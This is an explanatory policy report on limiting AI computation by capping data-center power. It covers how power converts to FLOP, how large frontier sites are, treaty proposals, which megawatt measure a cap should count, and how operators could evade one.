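# Capping AI Compute by Limiting Data-Center Power

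## What a power cap is and who has proposed one

A power cap is a legal or treaty limit on the megawatts that data centers may have or draw. In AI policy, it is a way to limit computation without measuring it directly. Developers build and run AI models on specialized chips that need electricity, so limiting the electricity also limits how many chips can work at once. Governments have restricted data centers before, usually to protect the local grid. Limiting gigawatts specifically to restrain AI is a newer idea, and little has been written to support it. The clearest statement of it is a 2026 blog post a few paragraphs long. Most people who draft AI treaties have chosen to set limits in other units.

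### From the grid connection to the chip

A data center gets its electricity from the public grid or from on-site generators. The electricity passes through transformers and an uninterruptible power supply, usually batteries that cover short outages. Some of it then powers the computing equipment (servers, storage and the network between them), and the rest powers the cooling, lighting and other building systems. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in *Energy demand from AI* that these shares vary greatly between types of data center. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site with more chips needs more cooling, and much of the cooling equipment is bulky and stands outdoors.

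Engineers describe this split with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with a 100 MW supply and a PUE of 1.25 has 80 MW left for computing, called its IT power. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Some of the IT power goes to ordinary processors, memory and network gear rather than AI chips. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to estimate the power of the whole facility, which implies that AI chips use about 40 percent of the total.

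A megawatt measures the rate of energy use and a megawatt-hour measures the amount, so a site that draws 100 MW for ten hours uses 1,000 MWh. Computation also has units for rate and amount. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware, while FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, measures the size of a training run. A cap in megawatts limits the speed. For example, training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, reportedly used 0.31 TWh, or 310,000 MWh (Ritchie, *How much electricity does AI consume?*). A site drawing a steady 1,000 MW would use that much in 13 days, while a site capped at 100 MW would take a little over four months, so the cap would delay the run but not prevent it.

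To compare chips of different makes, analysts count in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* fixes the unit at 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the draw of 10,000 of them at about 10 MW, which makes roughly 1 kW for each chip with its share of the server. The chain from supply to computation then fits on one line:

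computing speed (FLOP/s) = power supply (W) ÷ PUE × energy efficiency (FLOP/s per watt of IT power)

The 100 MW site above could run about 80,000 H100-equivalents, with a top speed near 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Halving its power supply would halve that speed if the equipment stayed the same. The case for a power cap depends on this proportional relationship between power and speed. The relationship holds only while computing speed per watt stays constant, but speed per watt rises with every generation of chips.

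A power cap applies to all of a data center's computing together, and a power meter doesn't show what the chips are computing. Training produces or improves a model, and inference runs a finished model to get outputs. Nobody outside the companies knows well how the electricity divides between the two. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that inference takes as much as 80 to 90 percent of AI computing power. But *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that developers use many times the compute of a final training run on experiments and on models they never release. Ritchie relays a calculation that ten billion chatbot queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would make up only about 2 percent of the electricity AI-focused data centers used in 2025, which leaves most of it unexplained.

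### How much power AI uses

A traditional data center draws 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA, and a very large AI site can draw more than 100 MW. In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 MW of IT power. The site is in Memphis, Tennessee, and belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was second with 1,037 MW, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, was third with 824 MW. At the start of that month, New Carlisle had led the list and Colossus 2 had been at 946 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, one gigawatt is enough to power around a million American homes.

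These sites get different amounts of computing from each megawatt. According to Epoch's figures, Colossus 2, which mainly uses Nvidia chips, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. New Carlisle, where Amazon installs its own Trainium chips, has about 790.

In September 2026, Epoch's Axel Campos and Ben Cottier reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found that the power of leading systems doubled every year between 2019 and 2025, so growth seems to have sped up, though the two studies do not measure quite the same thing. Computing capacity at the record site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, faster than power largely because newer chips do more computation per watt. The power trend may not last. If it did, the largest site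 would pass 4 GW by mid-2028. The largest site Epoch now tracks for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW, though a company could still start a larger one in time.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts worldwide data-center electricity consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and expects 950 TWh in 2030. Ritchie cites IEA figures showing that AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh in 2025, just under a third of all data-center electricity and about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity. The IEA expects AI-focused consumption to triple by 2030, which would bring it to about half of the data-center total. For some years, a cap on all data centers would therefore apply mostly to computing that has little to do with AI.

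The total for AI also depends on whether one measures peak or average power. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power at once. The IEA's 155 TWh, spread over a year, averages less than 18 GW. Both numbers can be right, since many of the chips arrived during the year, and Epoch finds that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Anyone writing a limit in gigawatts has to specify whether it applies to peak or average power.

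### The case for counting power

A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a shipping container, but a site with a hundred thousand of them needs about 100 MW, with a substation and cooling plant large enough for outsiders to see. Epoch AI, which has no inspectors or legal powers, has used satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the power of 99 AI sites. Together they have 20.4 GW, including 15.7 GW of IT power, while New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. Epoch estimates that about 80 percent of its figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a very large site from a medium-sized one, but not to catch an operator who runs 10 percent over a limit.

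Large power supplies also take time to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for heavy construction but slow compared with a software project or a shipment of chips. The grid takes longer to expand. Tanner and colleagues note that permits for new power plants and high-voltage lines can take more than a decade in the United States and the European Union. This slow pace shows in the IEA's scenarios for data-center demand in 2030, the highest and lowest of which are each within about 100 TWh of the base case of 945 TWh. Ritchie explains that much of the supply up to then is already locked in. A government that wanted to restrain new capacity would therefore have some warning before it came online.

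The third advantage is that data centers' power use is already documented. An operator who wants 200 MW from the grid has to request it from a utility, the utility has to agree to deliver it, and a meter records the draw. In the European Union, large data centers must also report their total energy consumption under the energy efficiency directive. None of this requires inspecting anyone's software. The weakness is on-site generation, which a utility's records may not include. Ostrovsky describes how AI companies, short of grid connections, have turned to their own gas turbines.

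### The proposal for a limit in gigawatts

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, makes the clearest proposal for a power cap on AI. Written before Chinese president Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, it proposes that the two countries agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers they may build. The post argues that recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, depends heavily on massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit on additions would cause a significant delay. It offers no evidence that self-improvement depends on new capacity in this way. If the gains came mainly from better algorithms on existing hardware, a limit on new data centers would delay little.

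The obvious objection is that neither country would trust the other to comply. The author answers with nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and borrows three things from it:

- **Declared facilities.** States declare their nuclear sites and the IAEA verifies the declarations. Data centers of a gigawatt or more would take the place of those sites. The author thinks them easier to find than enrichment plants, since they are visible from space and give off a great deal of heat.
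- **Materials accounting.** The IAEA keeps accounts of fissile material, with seals and cameras to back them up. The counterpart would be an account of processors, AI chips and memory, which pass through a supply chain with few chokepoints.
- **On-site inspections.** A new organization would visit data centers, as IAEA inspectors make routine visits to nuclear sites and can demand access at short notice.

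The second item does not concern power, but it probably matters more than the author acknowledges. Under a limit on additional gigawatts, the owner of an existing site could still replace old chips with better ones, and only a count of chips would reveal this. The threshold in the first item is also far too high. Only two of the 99 sites in Epoch's data have at least a gigawatt of IT power, and together they account for 2.3 of the 15.7 GW total. A company could keep building 900 MW sites without declaring any of them. The post also gives no number of gigawatts and does not mention sites already under construction.

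The author argues on economic grounds that customers are years away from absorbing what present models can do, while spending on data centers keeps compounding and no company can slow down alone without losing its position. An enforced limit would let them all slow down together. Other countries could join and would be allowed to build more to serve their own populations. The author expects the stock market to fall, but prefers a fall now to a worse one later.

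Neither the US nor the Chinese government has taken this up. The September summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Stan's (2026) *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. After a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions no limit on data centers. On the day Bessent spoke, President Trump warned that any slowdown in American construction would affect the country's lead, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*.

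China has its own reasons to refuse a power cap. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, points out that China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States and would be accepting a cap just as that advantage began to matter. An equal cap in gigawatts would also allow China less computing than the United States if its chips were less efficient, and Bessent thinks that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

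Other international proposals to limit AI's power use in watts are hard to find. Tanner and colleagues reviewed the OECD's AI principles, the G7 code of conduct and the relevant United Nations texts, and describe no cap on AI's energy use in any of them. Domestic measures come closer. They include a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on new AI data centers, and the pauses on grid connections that some states and countries have tried.

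### Treaty drafts that count operations and chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of the more detailed plans for an international agreement, and none sets a threshold in megawatts. Four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. The other four set thresholds in other units. They are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the draft agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The last column of the table converts their hardware limits into power at 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which is only a rough guide because newer chips need less power per H100-equivalent.

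| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above | Power at the hardware limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for post-training | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s | 16 kW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10 MW; 0.1 MW |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 100 MW; 1 MW |

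The strictest draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It forbids training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what a recent frontier model takes, and post-training (further training of an existing model) above a tenth of that limit. They argue for a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and a limit that is too high could do enormous harm. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models of a given size more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

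A power cap could not prevent a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 10,000 H100s at half their top speed can complete one in a little over two days on about 10 MW, and hundreds of ordinary data centers are that large. Scher and colleagues therefore propose regulating the chips. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as sixteen American homes, which is too little for a utility to notice.

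Limits in FLOP/s are the most similar to a power cap, because they too restrict the speed of hardware regardless of its use. *A Narrow Path* combines a limit on cluster speed with a limit on the size of training runs, and the two reinforce each other. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years of continuous computation, so a developer who wanted to exceed the limit on run size would first have to exceed the limit on cluster speed. A cap of 10 MW per site would have much the same effect with H100s. The power cap would loosen each year as chips improved, while the limit in FLOP/s would stay the same, though better algorithms would weaken both.

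Five of the eight plans include monitoring power consumption to find undeclared facilities. The proposal on Continuations would instead have the parties agree to limit the power itself, measured in gigawatts. An inspector could then check much of the agreement from outside the building, and would learn very little about what the machines inside were doing.

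## Choosing which megawatts to count

A treaty that limits a data center to 300 MW has to specify what that figure measures. Engineers describe the size of a site with at least four figures, and the largest can be more than twice the smallest. Even specialists mix them up. Abreu's *Powering AI*, a review of how American states regulate data centers, describes a facility drawing 500 MW with a PUE of 1.56 and puts its overhead at 280 MW. That is right only if the computing equipment alone draws 500 MW, in which case the whole facility draws 780 MW. If the whole facility draws 500 MW, the overhead is about 180 MW. The mistake does little harm in a policy review, but if a treaty left the same ambiguity in a 500 MW limit, a party could apply the limit to the computing equipment alone and draw an extra 280 MW for overhead.

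### One campus under a 300 MW cap

A campus's size in megawatts depends heavily on the definition, as a hypothetical example shows. Five 100 MW transformers, including one spare, connect the campus to the grid. The utility has agreed to deliver 400 MW. The halls can supply 280 MW to computing equipment, which takes 350 MW in total at a PUE of 1.25, and the owner is keeping the remaining 50 MW for growth. Because the chips never all work at once, metered demand was 250 MW in the busiest hour of the year and averaged 200 MW.

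| Measure | What it counts | The campus | 300 MW cap | Most IT power in use at once under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | the maximum power that the site's electrical equipment is rated to carry | 500 MW | broken | 160 MW |
| Contracted capacity | the maximum power that a grid operator or supplier has agreed to deliver | 400 MW | broken | 240 MW |
| IT power | the power available to computing equipment, without cooling and losses | 280 MW | met | 300 MW |
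| Metered load, peak | the highest draw that the meter records | 250 MW | met | 240 MW |
| Metered load, average | the recorded draw, averaged over the year | 200 MW | met | 300 MW |

The last column assumes that the owner rebuilds the campus to fit each version of the cap, keeping the same PUE, one spare transformer and the same ratio of average to peak load. The loosest versions allow almost twice as much computing as the strictest, or 300,000 chips instead of 160,000 at 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

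### Nameplate capacity and spare equipment

Nameplate capacity is the easiest figure to check, but the worst guide to how much computing a site does. Manufacturers stamp a rating on each transformer, and an inspector can compare these ratings with the permits. The owner has the design drawings, and local permit offices often have copies. Substations usually stand outdoors, so the number of transformers is hard to hide. But a site can do more computing within a nameplate limit by replacing its chips with better ones, improving its cooling or running its equipment harder.

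Nameplate capacity is almost always higher than the power a data center draws, because data centers duplicate equipment in case some of it fails. Engineers write N for the number of components needed for normal operation, so a site with one spare has N+1 and a site with two complete sets has 2N. A 2N site that draws 300 MW therefore has 600 MW of transformers, while a site with the same computers and no spares has 300 MW. A cap on nameplate capacity would treat the first site as twice the size of the second.

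A nameplate cap would also reward operators for giving up their spares. Under a 300 MW nameplate cap, the invented campus could raise its usable IT power from 160 to 240 MW by using its spare transformer for ordinary supply. A hospital or a bank would be reluctant to run without a spare. An AI developer might be willing to, since a training run can tolerate brief slowdowns, as Abreu points out, and can usually resume from a saved copy after an outage. So the cap might restrict ordinary computing more than the AI training it was meant to limit.

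Backup generators add a second set of ratings. Most data centers in the United States need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that operators often size the generators to carry the site's peak load, which makes the permit a useful clue. But backup capacity is sometimes far below the peak, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. A cap based on generator capacity would therefore miss much of the load at the sites that matter most. Adding generator capacity to transformer capacity would count the same load twice. The sensible rule is to leave out generators that run only in tests and emergencies and to count any that the operator may run as regular supply.

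### Contracted capacity and power made on site

The utility and the customer each have a copy of the connection agreement, so an inspector can compare the copies without visiting the site. The megawatt figure in the agreement is also set before the site opens, so a government could refuse new capacity before anyone had bought the chips.

Contracted capacity can overstate or understate how much computing a site does. It overstates computing when a customer reserves more power than it uses. The campus has never drawn more than 250 MW of its contracted 400 MW, and a developer that is unsure where it will build may file several speculative requests, as many have in Texas. Unused capacity doesn't power any computing, but it allows a site to grow without requesting more.

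Undercounting is the more serious error. Behind-the-meter generation does not pass through the grid connection, so the contract does not cover it. If the campus built a 200 MW gas plant, it could cut its contract to 200 MW, comply with a 300 MW limit on contracted capacity and keep every chip running. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, by the American advocacy group ARI, describes a similar case, unrelated to a cap, in which xAI ran gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Tennessee before the site had its full grid connection. Outsiders learned the extent of this generation from flights that civil society groups had commissioned.

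American regulators now encourage arrangements of this kind. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, directed PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to write rules recognizing that large loads next to power plants can limit how much they take from the grid, as FERC (2026) recounted the following April. The rules concern "co-located load", which a later order by FERC (2026) describes as customer load connected on the power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid. Such a site can have a very large load despite a small grid allowance. A cap on contracted capacity would therefore also have to count the rated output of every on-site generator that may run regularly.

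The limit would also have to cover power that the utility may interrupt. Some customers get a connection sooner by agreeing to cut their load when the grid is short. Abreu cites a Duke University study that found the American grid could take nearly 100 GW of new load if large customers accepted small cuts during the year. A data center with such a contract has full power in almost every hour, so a limit on guaranteed capacity alone would miss most of its computing.

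The American rules for large loads show how differently lawmakers can draw the line. None of them caps power. They determine which customers pay for grid upgrades, go through a review or get faster permits:

- In June 2026, FERC issued separate orders on large loads to six regional grid operators, according to the energy research group RMI. A guide for the public by FERC calls a large load "a very large electricity user" and gives no number in that definition. Hissom, a utility accountant writing on a trade site, puts the size at 20 MW and above, which is also the test in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill.
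- A Texas law, SB 6, makes customers of 75 MW or more pay transmission fees and upfront costs, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.
- A federal executive order of July 2025 speeds up permits for AI data centers above 100 MW, as Abreu reports.

The AI Now Institute proposes wording that would suit a cap better. It wants states to review every project that will "use, plan to use, or are able to use" 20 MW or more, even if the project generates all its own power. Under a 300 MW limit with that wording, the campus would exceed the limit despite its modest meter readings, because its halls are able to use 350 MW.

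### IT power and better cooling

IT power is the closest measure of computing because it counts only the electricity that runs the machines. But only the operator has a reliable record of it. As ARI notes, a utility sees a site's total load but not how it divides between computing and cooling. In a colocation data center, where customers install their own servers in rented space, even the operator may not know exactly how much power its customers' machines draw.

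The European Union has already put IT power into law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW to report to a European database every year. At 1 kW per H100-equivalent that is about 500 chips, so the rule applies far below the scale of frontier AI. It contains two definitions that a cap could borrow:

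- **Installed IT power demand** is the sum of the nominal power demand of all the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms.
- **Rated IT load** is the maximum load of such equipment that the building's power distribution and cooling can handle while keeping the service as reliable as intended.

Operators report installed demand, but may report rated load if they cannot determine installed demand. The difference is minor for an efficiency survey, but it can decide whether a site complies with a cap. The invented campus has a rated IT load of 280 MW. If its halls were half empty, its installed demand would be 140 MW, so it would meet a 150 MW cap on installed demand but exceed the same cap on rated load. Rated load is the better choice for a cap because it changes only when someone rebuilds the power or cooling equipment, while installed demand changes whenever the operator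 adds servers.

The regulation also has operators report a weighted average if installed demand changes during the year, a rule no cap should copy. A campus that had 100 MW of equipment until the end of September and 280 MW afterwards would report 145 MW for the year, and the report would not be due until the following May. To enforce a cap, regulators need to know the highest value soon after the change.

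An inspector would confirm IT power by going inside, counting the servers and reading the ratings of the power supplies and cooling units. An outside estimate is possible but rough. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Converting facility power to IT power then requires an assumption about PUE.

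Better cooling is the main way the ratio of facility power to IT power (PUE) changes. Abreu gives an industry average PUE of 1.56 and a Google average of 1.09. A 400 MW supply leaves about 256 MW for computing at a PUE of 1.56 and 367 MW at 1.09, or 43 percent more. According to an explanatory note in the European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (March 2026), improving a data center's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 can cut its electricity use by 25 percent. That assumes the operator keeps the same computers. Under a cap on facility power, an operator would more likely use the same amount of electricity and run a third more computers.

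This gain is limited because PUE cannot fall below 1. A site with a PUE of 1.2 could add at most 20 percent to its IT power by improving its cooling. Counting IT power closes the loophole, but it also removes an incentive to save energy, since a site with wasteful cooling could have as many chips as an efficient one. The limit also has to use the right kind of PUE. The usual figure is a facility's energy use over a year divided by the energy its IT equipment used, while Epoch AI uses peak PUE, the capacity of the whole facility divided by its IT capacity. Peak PUE tends to be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

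### Metered load and batteries

Metered load is the only one of the four figures that measures how much power a site draws rather than how much it could draw. The utility records the load at the grid connection, and the operator has its own meters inside. An inspector would check the meters and confirm that no supply bypasses them. The EU regulation is a good model here because it requires operators to measure the total energy from every supply, including backup generators, before it enters the site's distribution system. Operators measure the computing equipment's share separately at the uninterruptible power supplies.

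For metered load, it matters a great deal whether the limit applies to the peak or the average. The ratio of average to peak load, called the load factor, ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 in data centers, according to Abreu. A 300 MW limit on the average would therefore permit peaks of about 330 to 600 MW, depending on the load factor. Abreu also warns against confusing the load factor with the share of rated capacity in use. A site that peaks at 85 percent of its rated capacity and has a load factor of 0.9 uses 76.5 percent of that capacity on average.

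A limit on average power suits a concern about total computation, because yearly energy use limits how many operations given chips can perform. It does little to limit speed, since a developer could run everything at full power for the three months of an important training run and slow down for the rest of the year. A limit on peak power prevents that, but the amount of computing it allows depends on the weather. Cooling needs the most power on the hottest afternoons, so a site that stays within 300 MW in July has room for more computing in January. At a PUE of 1.25, the campus could use 240 MW for computing. If cold air lowered the ratio to 1.1, it could use 273 MW.

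Batteries also complicate measuring the peak. Suppose the campus draws 300 MW from the grid and 50 MW from batteries for four hours. The grid meter shows compliance, while the site uses 350 MW. Recharging the batteries then takes 200 MWh plus losses, so the campus can keep this up for hours but not for weeks. A meter between the batteries and the computers would detect the extra power, and a limit on average power at the grid connection would count the recharging anyway.

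The larger weakness is that a metered limit does not restrict how many chips a site may own, and idle hardware uses far less power than working hardware. An operator could install 600 MW of computing equipment, comply for years by running half of it, then turn on the rest when it decided to break the limit. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so 300 MW of idle equipment would tie up almost $8 billion. That would deter most companies, but a government preparing to leave a treaty might accept the cost.

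Operators can at least obey a metered limit quickly. Abreu describes a trial at an Oracle data center in Phoenix in May 2025, in which software cut the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand. It did this by slowing or postponing less urgent work, without any hardware changes. The same software could restore full power just as fast.

### Building, campus, company or country

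The limit also needs to specify which equipment is counted together. If each building is counted separately, a 300 MW limit has almost no effect on the largest sites. Each building at Abilene uses about 147 MW by Epoch AI's estimate, and the whole site has 824 MW of IT power. The owner could keep adding buildings of that size without exceeding the limit.

The campus is the natural unit for an inspector, since its buildings usually share a substation, a fence and an operator. But one operator's campus can be part of a larger park. The European Commission treats a structure or group of structures as a single data center, and requires a separate report for each data center in a park. Under a cap with the same rule, a single AI developer could rent three 300 MW data centers in one park, each run by a different operator, and each would be counted separately.

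Treating all nearby sites as one would be the opposite mistake. Epoch AI was looking for one of the sites of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, and also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft there. A rule based on distance alone would give the three rivals a single allowance. A better rule would combine sites if they share an owner, an operator, a main customer or a private high-capacity network link. The network link matters most for training because it lets separate halls work as one machine.

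A limit per company would apply to a developer across all its sites, but someone has to decide which company each megawatt counts against. At Abilene, Oracle runs the site and OpenAI uses it. According to Epoch AI, such arrangements are often secret, and it is not always clear who uses which part of a data center. Counting the power against the owner would limit cloud companies but leave their customers free to rent from several of them. Counting it against the user is closer to the purpose of the cap, but inspectors would then need the rental contracts. They would also have to identify who is behind any shell companies, which the AI Now Institute wants states to stop developers from using to hide their identity.

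A national total avoids most of these disputes, because it does not matter how a country divides its data centers if all of them count towards one number. Maine provides a small precedent, capping data centers' share of in-state electricity sales at 25 percent, according to the AI Now Institute. However, a national total does not limit concentration within the country. A government with 20 GW to distribute could give 5 GW to one training site.

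The choice among the four measures matters just as much at this scale. EU data-center capacity should grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW by 2030, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The same article gives a 2030 consumption forecast of 114 TWh, which averages 13 GW. A 20 GW cap on the EU would therefore be 8 GW below the forecast capacity but 7 GW above the forecast average load.

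European reporting would be a start on checking a national total, since the database publishes the combined installed IT power and energy use of all reporting data centers in each member state. It would not help with a cap on individual sites, because each data center's figures are confidential and the top size category in the public data, "above 10 MW", covers both a regional cloud facility and a gigawatt campus. The next step is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), issued in September 2026, which will give each reporting data center a public efficiency label from August 2027. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinize it, as Mondaq's *Data Centres* explains, and in mid-November Eversheds Sutherland's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) still described the scheme as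 proposed.

The labels will not state a site's total electricity use, according to InfoCom. Data centers that serve only defense and civil protection are exempt from reporting. This exemption makes sense for an environmental label but would be a serious gap in a treaty, because a state could move its most sensitive AI work to those sites. The reported figures are also largely unaudited, and the March draft left auditing as an option to consider in a review due by 2029.

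### Training one model across several sites

A per-site cap rests on the weak assumption that a developer needs a very large site to train a very large model. Several sites can share the work, with each holding a copy of the model and processing its own part of the data. The sites periodically exchange the changes they have made to their copies so that all the copies stay the same.

Splitting the work across sites slows training by an amount that depends on how much data the sites exchange and how often. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and each takes two bytes. One full set of changes is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which a link carrying 10 trillion bits per second can send in 1.6 seconds. If the sites stop to exchange changes after every 20 seconds of computing, they lose about 7 percent of their time. These figures are invented, and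 real systems can avoid much of the delay by sending data while they compute. Sites with slower links can exchange less often, but their copies of the model then diverge between exchanges, and the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

With a 7 percent loss, two 300 MW sites do as much work as one site of about 555 MW. Splitting the work would gain nothing only if the loss reached 50 percent with two sites, or 75 percent with four. A per-site cap can therefore be ineffective even when developers split work inefficiently, because they still get most of the computing it was supposed to deny.

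Developers already train models across multiple data centers. Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) describes one such run. Companies publish little about how much this slows training, particularly over long distances, so outsiders can't say with confidence how well it would work across ten or twenty sites. Much other AI work, such as answering users' queries and running separate small experiments, needs no close connection between sites and can go to whichever data center has room.

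*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that inspectors would have to rule out both hidden data centers and large, decentralized collections of AI chips. Outsiders also know least about smaller sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 78 percent, and warns that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

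Lowering the limit per site helps only somewhat, because a developer can spread its chips across more sites. If the limit fell from 300 to 100 MW, a developer using 600 MW would need six sites instead of two. This would raise its costs and slow it somewhat, but it would also give inspectors three times as many sites to visit. A limit on the total power used by a developer or a country avoids this problem, because moving chips between sites doesn't change the total.

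### Which measure to use

The best measure depends on what the parties are willing to let inspectors see. If inspectors have to stay outside, they can use nameplate and contracted capacity. The parties can set a low threshold of nameplate capacity above which an owner has to declare a site and explain its spare equipment. Contracted capacity plus on-site generation suits a limit on new construction, such as the one proposed on Continuations, because the parties can apply it before a site exists.

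If inspectors can go inside, rated IT load is the strongest single choice. It tracks computing more closely than the other capacity figures, it does not depend on cooling efficiency, and an operator cannot raise it without physical work that someone might notice. However, it does not measure chip efficiency. Metered load is weak on its own because capping it does not limit idle chips, but it is easy to collect and hard to dispute.

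Rated IT load and metered peak load work better together than separately, because each limits what the operator can plausibly claim about the other. The campus declares 280 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.25, so it should never draw more than 350 MW, except to charge batteries. If the meters showed 380 MW with the batteries full, the operator would have to explain the extra 30 MW. Either the cooling was less efficient than declared or the site had about 24 MW of undeclared computing equipment, roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents. A reading below 350 MW would not rule out undeclared chips, since they might be sitting idle, so an inspector would still have to go in and count.

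## Setting the level and keeping up with more efficient chips

Whichever measure the parties choose, they still have to choose a number of megawatts, and they can only judge that number by the computing it allows. The conversion adds two factors to the line that runs from power supply to computing speed:

total computation (FLOP) = IT power (W) × energy efficiency (FLOP/s per watt of IT power) × utilization × time (s)

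Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that goes into useful operations. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. It differs from the share of power in use because a waiting chip still draws power.

### A 100 MW site filled with H100s

Suppose a facility draws 100 MW at a PUE of 1.25. Each H100 needs 1.275 kW with its share of the server and has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, a 90-day training run works out as follows:

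1. The power left for computing is 100 MW ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW.
2. That runs 80 MW ÷ 1.275 kW = about 63,000 chips.
3. Their combined top speed is about 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
4. At 40 percent utilization, the useful speed is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
5. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site performs about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The site would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the strictest treaty draft, in about 11 hours. It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly Ostrovsky's figure for recent frontier training, in 47 days. Real runs are about this large. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* estimates from Epoch AI's data that the largest run so far drew over 100 MW.

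The figure for power per chip is well supported. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the H100's own 700 W by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, which gives 1.27 kW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. The rule of thumb of 1 kW per chip is somewhat low and would fit 80,000 chips into the same site. A fuller count would include the network switches and management computers outside the servers, for which Epoch AI adds another 14 percent. With that addition and a PUE of 1.4, the site would hold 49,000 chips and perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

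A negotiator who multiplied a chip's data-sheet efficiency by a site's grid supply would overstate the site's computing. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt, but that figure counts only the chip's own 700 W. The example site gets 0.62 trillion FLOP/s per watt of facility power, less than half as much.

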